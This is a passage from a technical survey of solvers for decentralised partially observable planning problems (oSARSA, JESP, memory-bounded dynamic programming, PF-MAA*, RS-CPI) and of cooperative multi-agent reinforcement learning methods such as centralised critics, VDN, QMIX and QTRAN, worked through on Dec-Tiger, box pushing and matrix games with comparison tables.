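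In box pushing, for example, if a list is built on the assumption that robot 2 will ignore the large box, robot 1's best reply is to ignore it too, and the team never discovers that pushing it together earns the most.

### The oSARSA solver and its results

Peralez and colleagues built the sequential steps into oSARSA, a solver that Dibangoye and Buffet introduced in 2018. It is based on SARSA, a single-agent learning algorithm, but computes the statistics from the known model. It keeps only one list per step, and each episode goes through all n · h steps. At each step, the solver either takes the best reply or, with a probability that starts at one half, takes a rule from one of three simple policies, which are a random policy, a policy for agents that see the state, and a policy that ignores observations. It sometimes accepts a worse policy to escape a local optimum, but less often as the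 run goes on. At the end of an episode, it updates the lists from the last changed step backwards.

On 100-stage box pushing, oSARSA reached 2,366 with the simple policies and 791 without them. This is probably because the policy for agents that see the state sends both robots to the large box.

Peralez and colleagues compared this solver with a version that chooses all the rules at once by integer programming. Each run had one hour on one processor core, and they report the best of three. For two agents they also list FB-HSVI's values:

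| Problem | Stages | FB-HSVI | oSARSA, all at once | oSARSA, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 20 | 28.75 | 30.37 | 30.37 |
| Dec-Tiger | 100 | 170.90 | 169.30 | 170.91 |
| Recycling robots | 100 | 308.78 | 308.79 | 308.79 |
| Broadcast channel | 100 | 90.76 | 90.76 | 90.76 |
| Small grid | 40 | 28.55 | 29.89 | 30.93 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 100 | 94.24 | out of time | 94.35 |
| Mars rovers | 10 | 26.31 | 24.47 | 26.31 |
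| Mars rovers | 100 | 249.92 | out of time | 255.18 |
| Box pushing | 10 | 223.74 | 219.19 | 224.26 |
| Box pushing | 40 | 636.28 | 918.62 | 941.07 |

FB-HSVI remains competitive on recycling robots, the broadcast channel and most of the ten-stage problems, and falls far behind only on long box-pushing problems. Its shortfall of 0.52 on ten-stage box pushing is odd, because a finished run should come within 0.01 of the optimum. Either that run stopped early or the two solvers used slightly different versions of the model.

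On ten-stage problems, the solver ran out of time with three agents on Dec-Tiger and six on recycling robots when it chose all the agents' rules at once. When it chose the rules one at a time, it handled five agents on Dec-Tiger and seven on recycling robots, where it reached a value of 185.50. It still ran out of time with six agents on Dec-Tiger, because the model then has 729 joint actions and 64 joint observations.

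These values are not proven to be optimal. oSARSA converges to a near-optimal policy if it runs long enough, but it has no upper bound to show when it has done so. With five agents on Dec-Tiger, it reached 3.84 for four stages and −5.43 for eight. A team that used the four-stage policy twice, swapping left and right the second time if that helps, would get at least 7.68 over the eight stages. On the 100-stage small grid, a variant without the simple policies reached 82.14, against 78.37 for the full solver.

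### When some agents know what others know

In some teams, information flows one way. Each vehicle in a platoon, for example, can receive all the information the vehicle ahead has without sending anything back. *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs*, by the same group, covers teams in which agent 2 sees all of agent 1's actions and observations, agent 3 sees all of agent 2's, and so on.

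For such a team, the planner can find the best joint rule for a given list exactly, without an integer program. Suppose agent 2 in Dec-Tiger also learns which growl agent 1 heard, both have listened once, and one stage remains. If agent 1 hears left and opens the right door, agent 2 should open it too, whatever it heard itself. The expected reward is then 17.89 if the growls agree and −15 if they differ, or 9.5 overall. If agent 1 listens instead, the expected reward is 3.72 even with agent 2's best replies, so agent 1 should open the door.

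The planner works through every agent this way, from the best informed to the least informed. Its running time is proportional to the number of agents, actions and combinations of histories and actions. In the general case, a step finds only a best reply to the assumptions in a list, but here it finds the best rules for all the agents together.

Listening once and then following agent 1 is worth 7.5 over two stages, compared with −4 when the agents share nothing and 10.82 when they share everything. Fifteen rounds are worth 112.50, which is the best value the group's planner found for 30 stages. It uses point-based value iteration, which updates a lower bound at a growing set of sampled statistics. The group compared it with the same algorithm using integer programs, on 30-stage problems with a limit of 30 minutes:

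| Problem | Agents | Seconds per update, integer program | Seconds per update, hierarchy | Value, integer program | Value, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 2 | 1.63 | 0.18 | 91.81 | 112.50 |
| Mars rovers | 2 | 249 | 0.28 | 76.15 | 84.33 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 2 | 1,329 | 0.61 | 24.33 | 24.44 |
| Recycling robots | 2 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 93.73 | 93.73 |
| Recycling robots | 4 | 836 | 0.19 | 283.05 | 310.07 |
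| Recycling robots | 8 | out of time | 138 | – | 600.00 |
| Broadcast channel | 10 | out of time | 140 | – | 27.75 |

On two-agent recycling robots, even listing every joint rule took only 0.04 seconds per update and reached the same value.

The planner's error bound is loose. Let d be the largest distance from any reachable statistic to the nearest sampled one, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Without discounting, the error is at most c · d · h · (h + 1), where c is the largest absolute reward. To guarantee an error of at most 1 on 30-stage Dec-Tiger, d must be no more than about 0.00001.

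The group's more recent work has moved to two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) converts these into games that point-based methods can solve, and *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) adds the one-player-at-a-time steps. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) still names the very large decision space as the main difficulty, and notes that point-based methods offer little guidance on which statistics to sample.

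### When to prefer this route to forward search

Forward search is the better choice when a designer needs a proven optimum and the horizon is short enough for it to solve, such as twelve stages of Dec-Tiger. It is also better when nearly all histories merge, as in the recycling robots problem. RS-MAA* solves that problem exactly for 1,500 stages, so oSARSA's value for 100 stages, which is not proven optimal, has no advantage.

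FB-HSVI suits two-agent problems a little beyond that reach, when a solution guaranteed to be within 0.01 of optimal is enough. Sequential oSARSA is stronger for longer horizons or for three to seven agents, and an upper bound from a forward search can show how much its solution could still improve. If information flows one way through the team, the hierarchical planner is the obvious first choice.

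None of these methods handles large observation sets well. You et al. single out problems with thousands of observations per agent. Two agents with 1,000 possible observations each have 10¹² joint histories after two rounds.

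## Planning for long horizons with limited memory

One agent's policy tree for 100-stage Dec-Tiger has 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 nodes, too many for any planner to store. Planners for long horizons therefore limit either the number of trees they keep or the memory each agent may use, and they no longer guarantee an optimal result. Several of them are based on an exact method that builds policies backwards from the last stage.

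### Building policies from the last stage

Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2004) introduced the exact dynamic programming method in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*. It finds an optimal joint policy when the agents share a reward, and it also handles agents with different rewards.

At the last stage, a policy tree is a single action. A step called a backup then builds every tree that is one stage longer, each made of a first action and an existing tree for each observation. A backup turns N trees into |A| · N^|O|, so if none are deleted, a Dec-Tiger agent has 3, 27, 2,187 and 14,348,907 trees for horizons 1 to 4.

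After each backup, the planner deletes trees that no agent needs. How good a tree is depends on the state and on the tree the partner is following, so the planner considers beliefs x(s, q₂) over both. It keeps tree q only if q is strictly better than every alternative at some belief, and it tests this with a linear program:

> maximise υ subject to Σ x(s, q₂) · [V(s, q, q₂) − V(s, q′, q₂)] ≥ υ for every other tree q′,

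where the sum runs over all s and q₂, and the numbers x(s, q₂) are non-negative and sum to 1. If the largest possible υ is zero or less, q is dominated and the planner deletes it. Some random mixture of the other trees then does at least as well as q in every state and against every partner tree, so at least one optimal joint policy survives. Deleting one agent's trees leaves its partner with fewer cases to prepare for, which may make some of the partner's trees dominated. The planner therefore alternates between the agents until it can delete nothing more.

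The test deletes 12 of the 27 two-stage trees in Dec-Tiger, namely those that open a door and then act differently depending on the next growl. That growl is random, so such a tree is equivalent to a coin toss between two trees that ignore it. The other 15 survive, including some that look foolish. One of them listens and then opens the door the growl came from. The team's value is −63.18 if both agents follow this tree, yet it is the best reply to a partner who does the same.

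The same argument limits the number of survivors at every stage. If n trees remain, the next backup makes 3n², of which at most n² + 2n survive:

| Stages | Trees with no deletion | Trees made from the survivors | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 | 15 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 675 | at most 255 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | at most 195,075 | at most 65,535 |
| 5 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ | at most 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | at most 4.3 × 10⁹ |

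Deletion removes many trees at each stage, but this bound still roughly squares from one stage to the next. In a workshop paper with the same title, Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004) ran the method on the broadcast channel with 2 GB of memory. It completed four stages, one more than brute force, and at the fourth it held about 1% of the trees that brute force would have made.

The method uses the initial distribution b₀ only at the end, to pick the best pair of trees. Its lists therefore work for any starting belief, but most of its computation is on situations that never arise from b₀.

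Christopher Amato and his colleagues proposed a version that also deletes trees whose advantage is never more than ε. Oliehoek and Amato explain that the losses add up, with each round of deletions losing at most ε. With two agents, ten stages and one round per agent per stage, ε = 0.05 guarantees a total loss of at most 1. They add that saving much memory in practice often requires a large ε.

### Keeping a fixed number of trees

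Seuken and Zilberstein removed the growth in the number of trees in *Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for DEC-POMDPs* (2007) by keeping the same number at every stage. If each agent keeps three trees, every backup in Dec-Tiger generates 3 × 3² = 27 trees per agent.

The planner chooses which three to keep as follows:

1. It runs a simple policy, such as a random one, from the start up to the stage where the trees would begin. This gives a belief over states.
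2. It values all 27 × 27 = 729 pairs of trees at that belief and keeps the best pair.
3. It repeats this with new beliefs until each agent has three different trees, and then performs the next backup.

A 100-stage problem needs about 215,000 such valuations if every sampled belief yields a new tree. The work grows linearly with the horizon, and the method has solved problems with thousands of stages.

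The planner loses the guarantee in step 2 because it chooses each pair as if the agents were about to learn the sampled belief. Suppose it plans for three-stage Dec-Tiger and samples from runs in which both agents listen at the first stage. Pooling their two growls gives a probability of 0.97, 0.5 or 0.03 that the tiger is on the left. At 0.97, the best plan for the last two stages is to open the right door together once and listen once, in either order, which has an expected reward of 15.89. At 0.03 the best plan is the same but with the left door, and at 0.5 it is to listen twice.

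None of these plans uses the next growl, so the best three-stage policy the planner can build from them is to listen throughout, which has a value of −6 instead of 5.19. The missing tree is "listen, then open the right door if the growl comes from the left, otherwise listen". It is the best choice only when the probability that the tiger is on the left is between about 0.59 and 0.87. A single growl can produce a belief of 0.85, but pooled growls come in pairs and never produce a belief in that range. Keeping more trees or sampling other kinds of belief avoids this failure, but the planner cannot detect when this is necessary.

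The method also scales poorly with the number of observations, which is still an exponent in the number of trees a backup makes. When each agent keeps three trees, a backup makes 972 trees per agent in box pushing and 39,366 in the Mars problem, where step 2 would have to value 1.5 billion pairs at every belief. The improved version by Seuken and Zilberstein makes the complexity polynomial in the number of observations and comes with bounds on the additional error. Other researchers have sped up step 2 by treating it as a set of one-stage Bayesian games, like those in GMAA*.

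### Improving one agent's policy at a time

Nair and colleagues' JESP (Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies) starts from any joint policy. It fixes every agent's policy except one, solves the POMDP that the remaining agent faces, and replaces that agent's policy with the solution. It then moves on to the next agent and stops when no agent can improve. No replacement lowers the value and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so JESP always stops at an equilibrium.

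If both agents in three-stage Dec-Tiger start with the policy of always listening, the value is −6. Agent 1's best reply is to listen twice and then open a door if its two growls agree, which raises the value to −0.28. Agent 2's best reply to that is to do the same, which raises the value to 5.19, the optimum.

Suppose both agents start with the policy of opening the left door at every stage. The problem resets each time, so the growls carry no information. The team expects −15 per stage if agent 1 keeps opening the left door, −46 if it listens instead, and −100 if it opens the right door. The same is true for agent 2. JESP therefore stops immediately with a value of −45 over three stages, or −1,500 over 100, although the team would get −200 over 100 stages if both agents always listened.

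The usual remedy for poor equilibria is to restart from random policies. In one-stage Dec-Tiger, the outcome depends only on agent 2's initial action, and two of the three actions lead to a poor equilibrium. Ten restarts all fail with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%. Longer problems have far more equilibria, and the number of restarts they need is unknown in advance.

Cross-entropy search, which Oliehoek and his colleagues applied to Dec-POMDPs in 2008, improves all the agents' policies together. It keeps a probability for each action at every history of every agent. It samples a batch of joint policies from these probabilities, evaluates them, and shifts the probabilities towards the actions chosen in the best few. This search can also settle on a poor solution, so it needs restarts.

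### Finite-state controllers

With an infinite horizon, there is no last stage from which to plan backwards, and an agent that kept its full history would need unlimited memory. Planners therefore usually give each agent a finite-state controller, a fixed set of nodes that each specify an action. After each action, the agent's observation determines which node it moves to, so it only has to remember its current node. In a variant called a Mealy controller, the action also depends on the latest observation, so fewer nodes may be enough.

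Valuing a set of controllers takes one linear equation for each combination of a state s and a joint node m, which lists one node per agent:

> V(s, m) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · Pr(o | a, s′) · V(s′, m′).

The joint action at m is a, m′ is the joint node that follows observation o, and the sum runs over s′ and o. Dec-Tiger has two states, so two three-node controllers give 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 equations.

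Oliehoek and Amato show the best deterministic pair of three-node controllers for γ = 0.9. Agent 1 opens the right door only after two growls in a row from the left, and otherwise keeps listening. Agent 2 opens the left door only after two growls in a row from the right. With three nodes, each agent can count growls from only one side. The pair is worth −14.12, compared with −20 for always listening.

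Six nodes are enough for the three-stage routine: one for the first listen, two to record which growl was heard first, and three for the last action. Each round is worth −2 − 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 9.19, or about 3.645, and repeating it forever gives 3.645/(1 − 0.9³) = 13.45. Doubling the memory from three nodes to six raises the value by more than 27. But it also increases the number of possible controllers per agent from 19,683 to about 1.6 × 10¹², so listing them all soon becomes impractical.

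When controllers have few nodes, a randomised controller can outperform every deterministic one of the same size, but randomising has no such advantage for policies with full memory. Agents may also gain from a shared random signal, such as a coin flip that they all see. The signal carries no information about the state, but agents with little memory can use it to switch actions at the same moment.

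Planners optimise controllers in several ways:

- Policy iteration (Bernstein and others, 2009) performs backups on the controllers themselves and deletes dominated nodes. It can come within any ε of the optimum. Without deletions, however, the first three backups of a three-node Dec-Tiger controller would add 27, 2,700 and about 22 million nodes, and a guarantee of ε = 1 takes about 65 backups.
- Bounded policy iteration keeps the size fixed and uses a linear program to improve one node at a time. It accepts a change only if the value rises for every state and every combination of the partners' nodes, so it often gets stuck.
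- Nonlinear programming makes every action probability, transition probability and value a variable, and the value equations become constraints. Three-node Dec-Tiger has 144 variables. The exact solution is the best controller of that size, but the constraints multiply variables together, and practical solvers usually find only a local optimum.
- Expectation maximisation rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and treats them as probabilities of success. In Dec-Tiger, listening together becomes 0.818. It then alternates between computing how often the team is in each state and node, and shifting the controllers towards choices that succeed more often. The value never falls from one round to the next, but it can stop at a local optimum.
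- Genetic search keeps a population of controllers, then recombines and mutates the best. Barış Eker and Levent Akın's version found the best known policies on several benchmarks with long finite horizons.

JESP also works with finite-state controllers. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) fixes the controllers of all agents but one. The remaining agent faces an infinite-horizon POMDP whose hidden state includes the other agents' current controller nodes. The solution to this POMDP becomes that agent's new controller.

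### A search that discards slow starters

*Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** presents PF-MAA* (policy-finding multi-agent A*) for long finite horizons. PF-MAA* keeps the small-step search tree of the exact solvers but lets each agent remember only its last k observations. Its main change is to discard any partial policy that has made too little progress, because a loose heuristic would otherwise fill the open list with short partial policies.

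The user sets a limit of L expansions per stage. Each partial policy has a progress number of roughly L for every stage it has completed, plus a share of L for the part of the current stage it has settled. Likely histories count for more than rare ones in this share. The search discards a partial policy if the number of nodes expanded so far exceeds its progress number. For example, with L = 1,000 and two agents, a partial policy that covers two full stages and one agent's rule for the third has a progress number of 2,500. If the search reaches this policy after 2,600 expansions, it discards the policy. If L is large enough for the number of windows, the search is certain to produce a complete policy within h · L expansions.

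A heuristic for this search needs to rank good choices above bad ones, but it need not be tight. To compute its heuristic, PF-MAA* plans the next one to three stages as a small Dec-POMDP. For the remaining stages, it adds either the value the team would have if it could see the state or the highest possible reward for every stage. On 100-stage box pushing, the new heuristics led to a policy worth 2,433.5, compared with 1,864.5 for the ordinary Q-MDP heuristic.

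Koops and colleagues ran three fast settings, limited to 60 seconds each, and three slower ones with ten minutes each. These are the best values from each group, next to the published results of FB-HSVI and genetic search:

| Problem | Stages | FB-HSVI | Genetic search | PF-MAA*, fast | PF-MAA*, slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 50 | 80.7 | – | 79.1 | 81.0 |
| Box pushing | 20 | 458.1 | 468.1 | 466.3 | 475.0 |
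| Box pushing | 100 | – | 2,420.3 | 2,431.4 | 2,433.5 |
| Mars rovers | 100 | 249.9 | – | 222.0 | 234.1 |
| Small grid | 50 | – | 40.49 | 37.46 | out of memory |

On 100-stage box pushing, the three fast runs took nine seconds in total. Results are weaker on the small grid because good long-horizon policies there begin with moves that look bad over the next few stages, and the heuristic plans in detail only that far ahead. Mars has many windows to settle, and merging the rare ones raised the 100-stage value to 243.97.

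A longer window does not always help. Koops and colleagues note that better policies for 50-stage Dec-Tiger exist with a window of k = 4, but that there are too many policies at that length for the search to find them.

### Taking risks to escape a poor equilibrium

A window excludes everything older than k stages. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, published by Amit Sinha, Matthieu Geist and Aditya Mahajan in April 2026, presents RS-CPI, a method for agents that choose what to remember. Each agent has a few memory states, and at each stage its rule maps its latest observation and memory state to an action and a new memory state. RS-CPI goes through the stages from last to first, improving one agent's rule at a time. As in JESP, the result depends on the initial rules, and RS-CPI makes two changes to reduce that dependence.

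The first change is to value uncertain outcomes optimistically. Instead of the expected value of a random reward X, the planner maximises

> (1/λ) · log E[e^(λX)],

which gives extra weight to high rewards when λ is positive and approaches the ordinary expected value as λ falls to 0. Sinha and colleagues illustrate it with two agents that each choose a or b. The team earns 2 if both choose a, 6 if both choose b, and −10 if they differ. If agent 2 chooses a with probability 0.9, agent 1's expected reward is 0.8 for a and −8.4 for b, so JESP ends with both choosing a. With λ = 1, the optimistic scores are 1.89 for a and 3.70 for b. Agent 1 switches to b, agent 2 follows, and the team earns 6. RS-CPI starts with a positive λ and lowers it steadily to 0, so that the final rounds optimise the ordinary value.

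The second change moves each rule only part of the way towards the best reply. A full move would make the policy deterministic after one round, and if one agent never chooses b, even an optimistic partner has no reason to try b.

In Dec-Tiger with two memory states, the method without partial moves always ended at −2 per stage, the value of always listening. With partial moves but no optimism, it reached 91.93 over 100 stages, and with both it reached 120.30. On 100-stage box pushing, RS-CPI scored 2,352, while every version missing one or both changes scored below 800.

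Sinha and colleagues prove that for any fixed λ, no update lowers the objective, and that the process converges. Once it has converged, no single agent can gain by changing its rule at a single stage. Each round takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the number of memory states.

This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. JESP escapes from always listening in the three-stage example because it replaces an agent's whole policy at once. With RS-CPI, an agent may need to start storing a growl in memory at one stage and using it at the next, and neither change helps without the other. This probably explains why the version without partial moves stayed at −2 per stage.

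The table gives RS-CPI's best value over five random starts for each number of memory states, next to the value of PF-MAA*:

| Problem | Stages | 1 state | 2 states | 3 states | 4 states | PF-MAA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 20 | −31.77 | 27.63 | 31.58 | 30.69 | 29.12 |
| Dec-Tiger | 50 | −80.90 | 54.11 | 71.64 | 69.71 | 81.03 |
| Dec-Tiger | 100 | −123.01 | 120.30 | 145.14 | 152.04 | 170.91 |
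| Box pushing | 100 | 2,228.57 | 2,352.18 | 2,410.70 | 2,421.33 | 2,433.53 |
| Mars rovers | 100 | 252.63 | 251.95 | 253.93 | – | 234.06 |

An agent with one memory state reacts only to the stage and its latest observation. This works very poorly in Dec-Tiger but is nearly enough in the two larger problems, box pushing and Mars. In box pushing, the robots move forward, turn towards the large box when they see each other, and push it together. The problem then resets and they repeat this. If a move fails, a robot can usually push the small box next to it instead. On Mars, RS-CPI's value of 253.93 is also higher than FB-HSVI's 249.92, but slightly below the 255.18 that Peralez and colleagues reached by choosing one agent's rule at a time.

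### Which method to try first

The fast settings of PF-MAA* are a good first choice for two agents with a few observations each and a horizon of 20 to a few hundred stages, because they return a policy within minutes and recent observations are often enough. RS-CPI or a finite-state controller suits problems in which an agent must act on something it learned long ago. Suppose a robot learns at the first stage which of two charging stations works, and needs to recharge at stage 50. A window of three observations no longer includes that information by then, but two memory states can store it for as long as necessary.

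For infinite-horizon problems, a designer can optimise small controllers with nonlinear programming or JESP, adding nodes until the value stops rising. Memory-bounded dynamic programming is most useful for problems with thousands of stages and two or three observations per agent. If the state space is very large but only the initial state is random, IDPP, the JESP-based solver of You, Schutz and colleagues, is a better starting point.

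All these methods can stop at a poor solution without any warning. A few comparisons will often reveal it:

- A trivial policy does better. In Dec-Tiger, any result below −2 per stage is worse than always listening.
- Different random starts give very different values.
- The value falls when the agents get more memory. A larger controller can always imitate a smaller one, so the drop in 50-stage Dec-Tiger from 71.64 with three states to 69.71 with four means that the search missed something.
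- A short policy, repeated, does better. Four rounds of the three-stage Dec-Tiger routine are worth 20.76, and the best eight-stage policy is worth 12.22. One after the other, they give 32.98 over 20 stages. FB-HSVI reached 28.75, PF-MAA* 29.12 and RS-CPI at most 31.58, so none of the three found the best 20-stage policy.
- Changing two agents' actions together raises the value. In the trap where both open the left door, no agent can gain alone, but switching both to listening raises the reward at that stage from −15 to −2. With two agents and three actions each, there are only nine joint actions to try for each pair of histories.

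## Learning policies when planning is out of reach

All the planners so far need a complete model, with a probability for every transition and observation, and often no such model is available. A simulator of a warehouse or a battle can generate as many runs as needed, but its transition table would be too large to write down, and a real sensor's error rate may be unknown. Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning uses experience instead. The team acts, and the algorithm records the observations, actions and rewards and adjusts the policies to increase the reward.

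When a problem is small and only the numbers are missing, planning is the better choice. In Dec-Tiger, for example, a designer who can check where the tiger is could measure the accuracy of listening to within about 0.02 from 1,000 growls, then fill in the tables and run an exact solver. Learning a policy directly makes sense when there are too many states or joint actions to list.

Most current methods use centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use every agent's observations and even the true state, which a simulator can supply. Afterwards each agent acts on its own observations, as in planning. But a learner without a model can't use the plan-time statistic, because, as Garrido-Merchán points out, updating it requires the transition and observation probabilities. The main designs each replace a different part of the exact problem with an approximation:

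| Design | Part of the Dec-POMDP | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | The other agents' policies | An environment that each agent treats as fixed |
| Centralised critics | The exact value of a joint policy | A neural network's estimate, used only in training |
| Value factorisation | The search over joint decision rules | A separate maximisation by each agent |
| Recurrent networks | Observation histories | A fixed-length list of numbers |

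Many systems combine several of these.

### Independent learners

In the simplest approach, each agent runs a single-agent learning algorithm and treats its teammates as part of the world. In independent Q-learning, which Ming Tan studied in 1993, agent i keeps an estimate Qᵢ(ōᵢ, aᵢ) of the future reward if it takes action aᵢ after its history ōᵢ. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus its highest estimate for any action at the next step.

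An agent faces a stable problem only while its teammates' policies stay the same, as they do when JESP improves one agent at a time. Independent learners all change their policies at once, so the problem each one faces keeps changing. Suppose one Dec-Tiger agent listens twice and hears the tiger on the left both times. Early in training, its partner acts at random and opens a door two times out of three, which resets the problem. The tiger is then only 65% likely to be on the left, and opening the right-hand door while the partner listens has an expected reward of −29.8. Once the partner has learned to listen at both stages, the probability rises to 97% and the expected reward to 5.68. An agent that learned early in training never to open a door after two matching growls then has to unlearn this.

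Agents can also drive each other away from the best joint action. The Climb Game, which Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced in 1998, has one stage and these rewards:

| | Agent 1 plays a | Agent 1 plays b | Agent 1 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If the other agent picks at random, agent 1's average reward is −6.33 for a, −7.67 for b and 3.67 for c, and agent 2's is −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67. Both agents therefore shift towards c, which makes a even less attractive, since a gives a positive reward only when both choose it. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) trained independent learners on this game 50 times, and both agents settled on c, for a reward of 5 instead of 11. That pair is not an equilibrium, because agent 2 could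 raise the reward to 6 by switching to b on its own. Learning probably stalls there because the agents rarely try anything other than c.

### Centralised critics

Actor-critic methods split learning in two. The actor is an agent's policy πᵢ, and the critic is an estimate Q of the reward to come. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters in the direction

> average over runs of Q · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | ōᵢ),

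where ∇ log πᵢ is the direction that makes action aᵢ more likely after history ōᵢ. Actions with high estimates become more frequent. Because the agents don't need the critic once training ends, it can use information that no agent will have later.

Lyu and colleagues compare four choices of critic input: the agent's own history, the joint history, the true state, and both the joint history and the state. The last choice gives the critic the same inputs as the value function V(s, ō) in the exact recursion for evaluating a joint policy.

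Lyu and colleagues prove that, once the critics are accurate, a critic that takes the joint history changes the policies in the same average direction as separate critics do, although many researchers expected it to help agents coordinate. The value of agent 1's action given its own history is the average of the joint values over everything its partner might have observed and done, and agent 1's update takes this same average. In the Climb Game, a joint critic learns that both agents playing a is worth 11. The agents still end up at c because agent 1's update averages that 11 with the −30 and the 0 it gets for playing a when its partner plays something else.

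The joint critic's updates also vary at least as much from sample to sample as those of a critic for one agent alone. In another of their examples, two agents make breakfast. Cereal with milk is worth 3, pickles with vodka 1, and other combinations nothing. If agent 2 picks milk half the time, a critic for agent 1 alone always gives cereal 1.5, while a joint critic gives it 3 or 0, depending on what agent 2 picked.

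A critic that takes only the state is more seriously flawed under partial observability, because it can point the policies in the wrong direction on average. Lyu and colleagues demonstrate this with a version of Dec-Tiger that ends as soon as an agent opens a door. Their agents listen twice, and then each opens the door it thinks is safer, choosing at random if its growls disagree. From the start, this joint policy is worth

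> −2 − 2 − 12.175 = −16.175.

A state critic's value for listening is −18.175, whichever side the tiger is on. The tiger's position doesn't show how many times the agents have listened, and two of the three steps in a run are listens, so the critic's value is what the team would get if it listened again with probability 2/3 after each listen. The team would then listen three times on average instead of two, which gives 3 × (−2) − 12.175 = −18.175.

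The error is much larger after both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice. Listening once more and then opening the right door is worth 17.93 (the paper gives 19.93, which omits the −2 for the extra listen), but the state critic's value is still −18.175. Listening is useful only for the information it provides, but this critic gives it the same value whatever the agents have heard.

COMA and MADDPG, two influential methods, made state critics popular, but *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) calls these critics unsound for general Dec-POMDPs. Lyu and colleagues prove that giving the critic the joint history as well as the state removes the bias of state critics, although updates may vary more. They recommend this combination as the safe default because the state makes the critic easier to train in practice.

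Lyu and colleagues found that the bias did little damage on many of their benchmarks, and that the state critic did best in most of the StarCraft battles they tried. In a task where two agents push a box to a near target worth 10 or a far one worth 100, the team with the state critic reached the far target, while the teams with own-history and joint-history critics pushed it only to the near one. They attribute such results partly to the benchmarks, many of which let an agent do well on its latest observation alone.

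### When separate best actions form the best joint action

Value-based methods learn a joint value Q(ō, a) and have to find the joint action that maximises it. Large teams have too many joint actions to compare one by one, and at run time the agents can't confer about which is best. Value factorisation trains the joint value together with individual values Qᵢ(ōᵢ, aᵢ), so that each agent only has to compare its own actions. This works when

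> the joint action that maximises Q(ō, a) = the list of actions aᵢ that each maximise Qᵢ(ōᵢ, aᵢ).

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this the individual-global-max condition, or IGM. Two earlier methods guarantee it by restricting the form of the joint value:

- VDN (value decomposition networks) makes the joint value the sum of the individual values. Each term depends on one agent's action, so the sum is largest when every term is.
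- QMIX makes the joint value any function that never falls when an individual value rises. A neural network learns this function and may use the true state during training.

A sum never falls when one of its terms rises, so QMIX can represent everything VDN can. Each restriction is sufficient for the condition, but neither is necessary.

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) extends the condition to teams that must perform well under a set of possible models, since the real world may differ from the simulator. It shows that the VDN and QMIX restrictions are sufficient for the extended condition if they hold for every model in the set.

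In a Dec-POMDP the condition has to hold for every joint history, which is impossible in some problems. In the last stage of two-stage Dec-Tiger, the best joint action is to open the right door if both agents heard a growl on the left, but to listen if they heard growls on different sides. An agent that heard left can't tell these cases apart, so no individual values could rank its best action first in both. Son and colleagues claim to factorise any task for which the condition holds, so their claim does not cover Dec-Tiger.

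### A game in which factorisation misses the best payoff

Factorisation can fail even when the condition holds. Suppose two agents each choose A, B or C once. The team earns 8 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Individual values that rank A first would satisfy the condition, because both choosing A is the best joint action.

The table shows the closest fits to the nine payoffs, each counted equally, that a sum and a monotonic function can achieve:

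| Joint action | Payoff | Best sum | Monotonic, A ranked last | Monotonic, A ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 8 | −6.22 | −8 | 8 |
| One chooses A | −12 | −4.89 | −8 | −6 |
| Neither does | 0 | −3.56 | 0 | −6 |
| Total squared error | | 455 | 320 | 288 |

Against a random partner, A earns −5.33 on average, while B and C each earn −4, so the best sum ranks A last for each agent. VDN's agents therefore avoid A and earn 0.

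A monotonic function can rank A first, and doing so fits the data better than ranking A last when all nine joint actions are equally common. But learning agents mostly repeat the actions they currently prefer. If each agent chooses A in fewer than about 32% of trials, ranking A last fits better, and its advantage grows as the agents choose A less often. Even when the data are evenly spread, training in small steps can get stuck at the fit that ranks A last.

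In a game of this kind, Son and colleagues found that neither VDN nor QMIX reached the best joint action. VDN's agents chose C and B. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) repeats the test with a best payoff of 12 instead of 8. QMIX learned a value of −12 for the best joint action, and each agent valued B and C above A.

QTRAN restricts the joint value less than a sum does. It trains one network for the joint value and others for the individual values. The sum of the individual values, plus a correction that doesn't depend on the actions, has to equal the joint value at the agents' chosen joint action and be at least as high for every other joint action. In the game above, individual values of 4 for A and 0 for B and C meet this requirement with no correction. Their sum is 8 when both agents choose A, 4 when only one does and 0 when neither does, which is never below the true payoff. The sum is far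 too high when only one agent chooses A, but this doesn't matter, because the agents use the sum only to find the best joint action.

In the 2025 test, QTRAN recovered all nine payoffs. QPLEX, a later method designed to represent every joint value that satisfies the condition, also found the payoff of 12, but it valued joint actions with a single A at about −17.5 instead of −12. The paper's own method, which drops the monotonic restriction, also recovered the payoffs. Nine payoffs are easy to learn, so success on this test is weak evidence about performance on large problems. On SMACv2, a harder set of StarCraft battles, QPLEX did worse than QMIX on several maps.

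### Recurrent networks and what the benchmarks require

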